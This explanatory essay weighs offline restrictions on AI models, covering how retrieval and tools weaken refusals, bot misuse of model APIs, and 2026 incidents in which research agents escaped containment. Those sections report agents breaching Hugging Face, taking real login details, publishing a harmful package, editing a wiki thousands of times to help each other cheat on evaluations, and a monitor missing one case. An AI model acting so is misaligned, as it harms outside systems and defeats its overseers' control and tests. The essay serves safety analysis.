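Nearly all of the drop occurred with Wikipedia, although the study's abstract emphasizes the open web. Moving to the live web removed only another two or three points. Stereotyped answers followed the same pattern on BBQ, one of the bias tests, where a higher score means less bias. The average fell from 4.4 out of 5 without documents to 3.1 with Wikipedia, and stayed between 3.0 and 3.2 with the live web. In some of the bias tests, an agent built on a model with its safety training intact refused less often than a version with its refusals deliberately removed.

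A stored copy of the web would therefore not have solved this problem, although it helps with others. A developer who wants an offline product to refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original model needs to test it with its document collection connected.

The agents in that study differed from the plain models in their instructions to search and summarize, as well as in their documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more carefully. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, or with unrelated documents.

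Their results partly contradict the earlier ones. All five models were most harmful when a document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave the correct harmful answer 6.4 percent of the time with no documents, 41.3 percent when a document contained it, and 4.3 percent when the documents were only on the same subject. With these same-subject documents, the harmfulness of the answers, as opposed to their correctness, was roughly at or below the no-document level for three models, slightly above it for Microsoft's Phi, and clearly above it only for Qwen. Unrelated documents produced the safest answers, so a long input alone was not enough to make answers more harmful.

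The disagreement may come partly from what counts as a safe document. An automatic judge can rate a Wikipedia article on the history of a weapon as harmless even when the article answers a question about building one. Some of the safety in the newer study is also superficial, because models given unrelated documents often replied that they could not find the information rather than refusing to provide it.

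If documents containing answers matter most, the live web should be more dangerous than Wikipedia because it has more of them. At the Llama-3-8B rates from An and colleagues, increasing the share of dangerous document sets from 5.3 percent to a hypothetical 30 percent would raise unsafe answers from 9.2 to about 15 percent. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller difference between Wikipedia and live search, but they tested only five models, all fairly small.

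Evidence also suggests that the documents are only part of the cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer changes the model's task from judging a request to summarizing material. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The models still detected that the request was harmful but refused it less consistently. An offline model with a code tool could have the same weakness.

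Tool use can also make newer and larger models refuse fewer harmful requests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that using tools raised the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, the share rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent. The paper studied tools in general, so its result shows only that the problem extends beyond web search.

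### Training that restores refusals

Safety training has mostly taught models to refuse in plain conversation, but developers can extend it to searching. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) first trained a small Qwen model for accuracy alone, rewarding it for correct answers to about 79,000 ordinary questions that it could research in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model became more accurate and searched more often, but it also gave more harmful answers.

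They then mixed in about 12,000 harmful requests with a different reward. For a properly formatted answer, it was

*R* = 0.5 × (*F* + 0.01 × Σ 0.9^(*t* − 1) × *v*ₜ).

*F* is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. The sum covers up to three searches, and *v*ₜ is 1 if search number *t* is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. The model therefore earned more by explaining, say, the law on tracking someone's phone than by refusing outright, and lost a little whenever it searched for something dangerous. The table shows the results on 313 harmful requests and 500 trivia questions:

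| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers | Trivia answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search agent without further training | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search agent trained for accuracy | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Search agent trained for accuracy and safety | 0.2% | 54.9% |

The last version was both safer and more accurate than the model without documents. The penalty on searches was tiny compared with the score for the answer, but without it the rate of harmful answers rose to 5.8 percent. The penalty may have had this effect because training applied it directly to the search. Removing dangerous documents from the accuracy-trained agent's search results lowered its rate of harmful answers only slightly, from 36.3 to 35.2 percent.

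The method was less effective on a model with 3 billion parameters, which still gave harmful answers to 15 percent of the same requests. Zhan and colleagues did not test the method on the live web. It was less necessary for their larger model, with 14 billion parameters, because running that model as a search agent hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers, even before any special training.

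Ordinary refusal training may partly carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the point where seven open-weight models decide whether to call a tool. Training on written refusals also reduced harmful calls in the models that could still use tools normally. But in about a third of the cases where a model made a harmful call, it also wrote a refusal, so someone who checked only the text would have thought it had declined.

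Commercial developers now train models for these situations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests, including requests for help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. A developer able to do this training has less reason to take a model offline to get better refusals, because doing so also gives up the gains in accuracy from web access.

### Machine-written pages in search results

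A search-enabled model may read text that another model wrote. Suppose a content farm publishes an AI-generated review claiming that a blender can run for an hour. A chatbot finds the page and repeats the claim, and someone pastes that answer into a buying guide. The next chatbot finds two pages that agree, although neither is based on a test of the blender.

NewsGuard reported that chatbots were failing to distinguish AI-generated content farms from credible news outlets. The share of web pages that are AI-generated gives a rough estimate of how often chatbots might retrieve them. If between a tenth and a third of English pages are generated, and search results were a random sample of English pages, the chance that five results include at least one generated page would be between 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) and 87 percent (1 − 0.67⁵).

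Search results are not a random sample of the web. Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth in generated text was on obscure sites, which a good search engine should rank low. But Kale cites Cocktail, a set of tests that measures retrieval systems' bias toward machine-written text. If that bias is strong in commercial search engines, it would offset some of the benefit of ranking obscure sites low.

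The fact checks by Dolezal and colleagues also suggested that a generated page is not necessarily wrong. The greater danger is that a model treats repetition as confirmation, since copies of a single error look like independent sources.

Keeping a model offline only partly protects it from false or AI-generated text on the web. It cannot retrieve a false review posted this morning, but its training data may include false reviews from last year. A developer who retrains the model to keep it current also adds newer generated text, and the model then repeats any errors in that text without a link for the reader to check. A model trained entirely on text from before ChatGPT would mostly avoid the problem, but it would have no information about the years since.

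A fixed collection gives a developer more control over which sources a model uses. The model would answer the question about the blender's motor better from a library of product manuals and safety notices than from the open web or its own memory.

### Which tasks go better offline

Being offline makes answers worse when they depend on something recent or obscure. For this week's prices, a new law or the current head of a company, an offline model can only guess or state that it lacks the information. It also gives worse biographies and citations, even when the facts are old. Live search is worth having for these tasks despite its errors, as long as the reader can open the sources.

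Being offline does little harm to a model's answers when the user supplies the material, as when the model shortens an email or rewrites a paragraph, because search can only add facts that nobody asked for. It also does little harm when the model explains a well-established concept, where browsing lowered GPT-5's error rate by less than half a percentage point.

Working without documents mainly improves a model's refusals, and the improvement is largest for small models without safety training for search. A company that runs such a model for the public and doesn't need current information has good reason to leave out search and retrieval. The case is much weaker for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose refusals hardly changed.

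It is harder to tell whether web access improves answers about recent propaganda. An offline model that declines to comment on yesterday's rumor does better than a connected model that repeats it, but worse than one that debunks it. If the offline model answers anyway, it loses the advantage of declining and still lacks the evidence to debunk the rumor. For these questions, a developer may gain more by training the model to say when its evidence is poor than by adding or removing web access.

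## What an API or downloadable weights leave of the restriction

A company can keep its own chatbot offline, but its API customers decide what to do with the text they receive from its models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT without web access, it had been offering GPT-3 through an API for about two years. The restriction applied only to ChatGPT, and API customers could still connect OpenAI's models to any website.

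Connecting an offline model to a forum takes a short program with three steps:

1. The program collects something for the model to respond to, such as a new question on the forum, and puts it in a prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to the API and receives the model's text.
3. It submits the text to the forum from an account that the program's owner controls.

The model is used only in the second step, so it is still offline. But the first step gives it the equivalent of read access and the third the equivalent of write access, both over the owner's connection. If the program also acts on the model's text, for example by opening whichever page the model names next, the owner has built an agent from a model that the developer supplied without tools.

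### Bots from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, an account called thegentlemetre began posting long answers written by GPT-3 on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with more than 30 million users. Few people had access to OpenAI's API at the time, but the account's owner used a bot to get answers from Philosopher AI, another company's app that ran on GPT-3. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, told Gizmodo that the user had got past the test meant to keep bots out.

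The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that the account posted once a minute for just over a week. That pace would produce more than 10,000 posts, but the article mentions only hundreds, so the bot probably posted that fast only in bursts. Some readers took its posts seriously. Its answer to a question for people who had once been suicidal drew heartfelt replies and 157 upvotes, and The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* mentions hundreds of upvotes for other posts.

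The writer Philip Winston became suspicious of the speed and length of the replies. Ayfer then repaired the app's bot check, and the long answers stopped. OpenAI's limits on who could use the API had not prevented this, because a customer with access was passing the model's text on to strangers.

According to *Automated Trolling*, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, downloaded a publicly available language model in 2022 instead of using one through an API. He trained it further on a public collection of more than 134 million posts from /pol/, a notoriously hateful board on 4chan. He then had bots post the output of the new model, GPT-4chan, on the same board.

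Fortune (2022) counted 15,000 posts by the bots in 24 hours, or about ten a minute, while The Gradient gives more than 30,000 over a few days. The bots posted so often that users worked out what they were. Hugging Face, where Kilcher had shared the model, eventually blocked all downloads, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

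*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) gives evidence from early 2023 of text from an offline model being posted on the web. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", the same telltale phrase that Hanley and Durumeric found in news articles. Most of the accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Others looked like bots and kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named the network fox8.

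The accounts had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed a language model had written them. Of these, 980 were refusals to write something harmful or offensive, and another 148 were explanations that the model could not do what the operator had asked. One of the 148, which the operator's program had posted to Twitter, included the statement that the model "cannot browse Twitter and access specific tweets".

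These tweets were accidents, so they are a poor guide to what the bots usually wrote. Yang and Menczer could not be certain that ChatGPT had written the rest. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Its accounts had 74 followers on average, about 14 of which were other fox8 bots. The study did not measure how many people saw the tweets.

Auto-GPT, a free program released that spring, used the API to turn OpenAI's models into agents that could search the web. OpenAI was then still offering ChatGPT's read-only browser to people on a waitlist, though its plugins announcement acknowledged that many developers were already trying similar ideas. Yang and Menczer noted that programs like Auto-GPT made it easy to connect an agent to a Twitter account. OpenAI's caution limited what people could do in ChatGPT, but anyone with an API key could already go further with some effort.

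### Experiments and influence operations since 2025

By 2025, people were running such bots for longer and with clearer aims. 404 Media reported that researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich had secretly deployed bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025), none of the comments carried a disclosure, although a university ethics board had approved the study. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the model was, not how many people read its comments.

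The same year, Anthropic (2025) described a commercial influence service that used Claude both to write and to decide when its bot accounts should comment on, like or re-share posts by real people. This comes closer than the earlier cases to a model doing its own posting, but the service's software still had to carry out Claude's decisions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a person working alone in rural Bangladesh ran a program that used Claude's API to generate invented news in Bengali. Each batch had 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator turned the results into videos, and a second script scheduled them on YouTube well in advance.

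Another operation sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build a system that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and let them set how many artificial views a politician should receive. Anthropic also banned an account behind about 70 fake news outlets, some of which had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

People remained heavily involved in the operations that OpenAI found. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a user linked to the Russian network Rybar who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts but could not establish how they got there. In a separate campaign about an alleged cult leader in Argentina, operators had written instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

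In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that offered articles to news outlets under the names of invented journalists. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They ran a fake research center whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the center published was the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

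Both companies rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it.

| Operation | What did the posting | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | The researchers' bots | More than 1,000 comments |
| Influence service, 2025 | Bot accounts, at times Claude chose | Nothing went viral |
| Bangladeshi fake news | A script that scheduled videos | Category 3, but no evidence of a wider audience |
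| Malaysian election platform | Software running about 1,000 accounts | Category 2 |
| Tweets for the Rybar network | Unknown | From 57 to more than 150,000 views each |
| Iranian fake journalists | News outlets | Almost 100 articles |
| Russian research center | Mostly people | Category 5, OpenAI's first at that level |

The operation with the highest rating depended least on generated text. The Rybar tweets fit this pattern. All of them came from one prompt, but the account that posted the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, while the account that posted the least-viewed had 827. OpenAI concluded that this difference in followers mattered more than the use of a model to write the tweets. A bot network can publish a lot of text, but established accounts and news outlets are much better at getting people to read it.

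These cases are not a fair sample. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel ones, and a developer can investigate only what people do with its own models. Careful operators who use ordinary language and stay within their limits are also less likely to appear in such reports.

### Controls on API customers

A developer that sells API access can still decide who gets it and on what terms. OpenAI's strictest control was application review. According to Packt's *Going live*, OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people received its output, and the owner of a live application without approval could lose their API key. OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed, as the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records. Review continued after OpenAI removed the API's waitlist in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

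OpenAI ended pre-launch review in stages. From October 25, 2022, developers could launch without waiting for approval, and from November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, they no longer had to register their applications. Gizmodo (2023) quotes a March 1, 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the end of pre-launch review. Candid.Technology attributed the change to better monitoring, which let a mostly automated system replace the review queue.

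Review probably stopped some businesses from selling tweet generators, because a business has to advertise its product and a reviewer can look it up. OpenAI's changelog does not record how many applications the company turned down. Review was much less suited to stopping someone like the operator of fox8, who had no reason to apply. Reviewing an app also does not reveal what its users will do with it, as the Philosopher AI case shows.

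In October 2026, OpenAI began requiring prior approval again for services that let other people use its models directly. The rule exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features, so an app like Philosopher AI would probably not need approval today.

Usage terms can come close to imposing an offline rule by contract. The *Usage Guidelines* for AI21 Studio, run by an Israeli developer of language models, prohibited automatic posting to any public site where more than 100 people might see the text. A customer could build a bot for a seven-person team's chat channel, but could run a Twitter bot only if a person checked every tweet. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* similarly called for people to review each text before sharing it, put their own or their company's name to it, and label it unmistakably as AI-generated.

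Both rules would have prohibited the Reddit bots and fox8. But the API receives a prompt, not the address where the text will end up, so the developer usually cannot tell whether a person checked the text. OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit spam, scams, deceit and impersonation but contain no general rule against automatic posting. OpenAI is stricter about politics, and its help page on campaigning prohibits automated distribution of posts and comments, as well as fake endorsements and testimonials.

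Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can request in a given time, don't easily separate spam from ordinary business. If ChatGPT had written every original tweet and reply that the fox8 accounts ever posted, and they had posted them all in the 74 days between the registration of their first website and the end of Yang and Menczer's search, the entire network would have averaged only about 1,400 tweets a day, or one a minute. Both assumptions exaggerate the pace, and a busy online shop's customer service bot could still easily write more.

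Limits can still be a nuisance. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts in rotation, partly to get around them. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines, or 100 batches, an average of between three and four batches per account.

Identity checks had mixed results too. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for Iranian propaganda institutions still registered and verified accounts. Anthropic identified them partly because they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. Russian operators also reached ChatGPT, even though OpenAI does not permit access from Russia. A valid API key does not prove who is using it either. In one criminal case Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

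Developers can also run classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, on their models' output. The content filter that OpenAI offered API customers in 2021 was free but optional, so it mostly helped customers who wanted to avoid publishing something offensive. In the fox8 case, the model's own refusals caught more, but the operator published those too. In Malaysia, Claude refused several requests and identified one invented dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators reworded their requests and kept building.

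Classifiers applied after the text was posted did no better. Yang and Menczer tested Botometer, a tool for finding Twitter bots, and it missed nearly all the fox8 accounts. OpenAI's text detector did reasonably well when half the accounts were bots, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 ordinary accounts. The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some had scored highly for tweets as short as "thank you".

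Both developers banned the accounts behind the operations in their reports. A ban ends access immediately, but the text is usually online by then. OpenAI banned an API customer and a group of ChatGPT accounts that were running a romance scam on Indonesian men. By the time of the ban, the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used a chatbot built on the API for the opening conversations and typed some messages into ChatGPT themselves.

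Banned users also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again, so it has built detection around how the operation behaved, because behavior is harder to change than an account.

Tool defaults offer the least protection here. A developer can leave search out of its API unless a customer turns it on, and can choose not to provide a posting tool. That protects a customer who never meant to connect the model, but it doesn't restrict the forum bot described at the start of this section, which uses none of the developer's tools.

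### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up even these controls, because it can't see requests or ban accounts. Hugging Face could stop new downloads of GPT-4chan but could not delete the copies people already had.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model declined. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi.

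The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but hardly anyone saw it. The videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Losing accounts may set back a network like this more than losing access to a model, since an operator can switch models in an afternoon but takes much longer to build a following.

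Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December 2026. That October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A developer that keeps a newly dangerous ability out of its API may therefore gain some months before people can get something similar elsewhere.

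The gap hardly matters for comments and reviews. GPT-3 was good enough to post on Reddit for a week in 2020, and people can now run better models on an ordinary laptop. Spammers don't need the best open models, which require expensive hardware.

Developers that tighten their APIs may lose evidence of misuse. OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports, and it learned about the Russian research center in much the same way. When operators move all their work to downloaded models, investigators no longer get that evidence. I don't think this justifies selling access to known propagandists, but it is a reason to value monitoring as well as restriction.

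### How much the extra effort deters people

A defender of offline products can reply that most people are not propagandists and will not write a program or rent a server just to post something foolish. Some evidence supports this. After Ayfer repaired his app, Gizmodo noticed two new one-sentence replies from thegentlemetre that a person seemed to have typed.

A rough calculation helps to show who is likely to be put off. Suppose someone wants to publish *n* texts, copying each one by hand takes *m* minutes, and setting up a program to post them takes *F* minutes. If running the program takes no further effort, the extra work that an offline product creates is

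*E* = the smaller of *n* × *m* and *F*.

If copying takes one minute and setting up the program takes five hours, *m* is 1 and *F* is 300. Losing a minute will deter almost nobody from posting a single fake review, but someone with 50 to post loses 50 minutes and may well give up. For 15,000 posts, GPT-4chan's output on its busiest day, the extra work is the five hours of setup, or 1.2 seconds per post.

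The effort of copying therefore most deters people who want enough posts to make it tedious but too few to justify writing a program, such as a shop owner who wants a page of false reviews or someone who wants to flood a local forum during an argument. Deterring them is of some use to the people who run these sites, but the restriction has much less effect on the operators who publish most.

*F* has also fallen. Once one person publishes a program such as Auto-GPT, others can use it without writing their own. Chatbots can help with the rest of the setup, and an offline chatbot can write code as well as a connected one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. If such help reduces the setup from five hours to 20 minutes, a program saves the shop owner with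 50 reviews half an hour, and the offline setting adds 20 minutes to their work in total.

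## Whether the restriction holds against the model itself

A model in training or testing normally has no outside customers, so whether an offline restriction holds depends on the developer's setup and on what the model does inside it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models in research settings had accessed or changed things online that they should not have.

OpenAI made the first of these disclosures on July 21. Some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to stop it, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests.

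### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of outside organizations. Each was a security exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

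The six runs made up three incidents. The one with the most serious impact involved four runs, in which Claude took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

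The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all three by July 24. The two organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August among runs it had not realized were connected to the internet. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious. In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic reported that the runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Live monitoring could have caught them in progress.

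Anthropic had run these tests without the safeguards used on released models to measure what the model itself could do. It wrote that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the tests' safety depended on a restriction that was not in place.

The company conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The number of runs makes this risky. A barrier that fails in one run out of 1,000 will fail about 141 times over 141,006 runs. Two barriers that each fail that often, and independently, will fail together only about once in a million runs. But if both barriers rest on the same mistaken assumption, they can easily fail together, and the second adds little protection.

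The connection was open in these incidents, so they show what a model may do when it comes across an open connection, not a model defeating an offline restriction. In July, Anthropic thought Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward this belief despite considerable evidence against it.

The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The model that had stopped on its own may have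 done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

Telling a model that it is offline when it isn't can make the connection more dangerous, because the model then has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell the model that it should not access the internet, instead of claiming that it can't.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

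OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the web for tasks that involved looking things up. They were not authorized to post, but their access let them do it anyway. They posted mainly on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to share answers and help each other cheat on tasks OpenAI was using to evaluate them.

Published figures for the size of the incident differ, mostly because they measure different things. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and roughly 18,000 on all the sites in the first investigation. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) gives more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, which is consistent with 17,000.

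SiliconANGLE reports that the agents first posted successfully on May 24 and that the editing ended on June 22, a little over four weeks later, but Nolan writes that they used the wiki for roughly two months. The longer period may include visits or failed attempts before May 24, but four weeks is the better estimate of how long they were posting.

The WebGPT researchers warned in 2021 that a model might edit a wiki to support its own answers. These agents edited a wiki to help other agents with their answers, using more than 3,700 names, many of which referred to OpenAI.

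A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, but the agents kept posting. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers who investigated the incident, took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the activity.

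The collective published its findings on September 4, more than ten weeks after the editing stopped. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported that the company's employees had known about it for weeks. The company said it had historically treated such behavior as a research question to be described in research publications, not as a security incident. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

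On September 9, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) described further activity by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. They had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Some of this evidence fell outside the period covered by the collective's first report, so the agents may have kept posting elsewhere after they stopped editing DSEwiki on June 22.

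The case for read-only access depends on an agent not changing the web when it looks something up. The wiki incident is a reason to test whether an agent can write to the web, even when its task doesn't call for it.

### The offline test that reached a chatbot

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It reviewed each type of work before restoring access. On August 18 it announced stronger isolation and claimed that a breach of one job could not by itself open a route to the internet, SecurityWeek reported.

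On September 20, 33 days later, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot. The agent should have had no internet access and only stored material to work from. OpenAI attributed the incident to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

Asking a chatbot questions is minor compared with breaking into Hugging Face, but the incident undermines the August safety claim. That claim was about containing a breach of one job, and such containment offers little protection if the network rules leave a route open. OpenAI's explanation suggests that one such gap was enough to allow the incident.

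OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it strengthened its systems. It later said this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, which implies that it noticed the problem within a day. It published a report on September 25. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

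### How quickly anyone noticed

OpenAI noticed the September incident much faster than either company had noticed the earlier ones:

| Incident | Began | Noticed by | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's January test | January | Anthropic, in August | After 10 to 34 hours of work | September 9 |
| Anthropic's three later incidents | April for the earliest | Anthropic, by July 24 | After 10 to 34 hours of work per run | July 30 |
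| DSEwiki posts | May 24 | A moderator, in June | June 22 | September 4 |
| Queries to a public chatbot | September 20 | OpenAI, apparently the same day | Pause began the same day | September 25 |

The moderator at DSEwiki could delete pages but had no way to stop the agents. Only OpenAI could do that, so what mattered for the number of posts was when OpenAI noticed. If agents post at a steady rate *r*, the developer takes *d* days to notice and then *s* days to stop them, the total number of posts is

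*P* = *r* × (*d* + *s*).

The agents made 17,000 posts on the wiki over 29 days, or about 590 a day. If OpenAI noticed on June 21, detection took 28 days (*d*) and shutdown took one (*s*). Stopping the agents as soon as it noticed would have prevented about 590 posts, while noticing after one day instead of 28 would have prevented nearly 16,000. The rate probably varied, and OpenAI may have learned of the posts before June 21. Even so, faster detection would have prevented far more posts than a faster shutdown, unless OpenAI had known about them for most of the 29 days.

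### OpenAI and Anthropic go offline

On October 23, OpenAI announced its move to offline training. By then, it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

One reason to treat these models differently from products is that they may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI makes this point in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which calls the new arrangement an "offline world". The stored version of the web that Kitson described lets the models keep practicing how to find and read pages.

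The stored web would have prevented the posts on DSEwiki, provided the agents had no other route to the internet. It would have helped less in the September 20 incident, in which the agent was already supposed to be offline. OpenAI seems to accept this limitation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI therefore added controls in case isolation fails, and described them on November 18.

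According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), one of these controls automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Another can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the average rate of the wiki posts, an agent swarm would write less than one post in that time. Whether the monitoring detects the problem matters more. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, which should help, but broad coverage does not guarantee that a monitor will identify a problem. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

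In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. A good safety case would have to explain both why the network restriction should hold and what happens if it fails.

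Anthropic moved in the same direction in two steps. In August, it made isolation from the internet the default for cybersecurity tests, including its own and those that outside partners run on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Such a test should connect only to the model's own API, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic allowed exceptions for tests that need the internet, after working out with the tester whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that strayed outside its task.

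In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The measure is therefore temporary in principle, but the condition for ending it is hard to meet.

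### Research models and released products

In the most serious of these incidents, Anthropic's models had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack and were running without their normal safeguards. The company thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It checked the three incidents it had studied closely and found that the safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that a separate safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, so they are better evidence about repeats of the same incidents than about new ones.

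The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the risk from products. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did. The tests also differ from what most customers ask for. Many released products have live web access by design, so they have no offline restriction for a model to get around. Their safety depends more on controls such as asking the user before acting.

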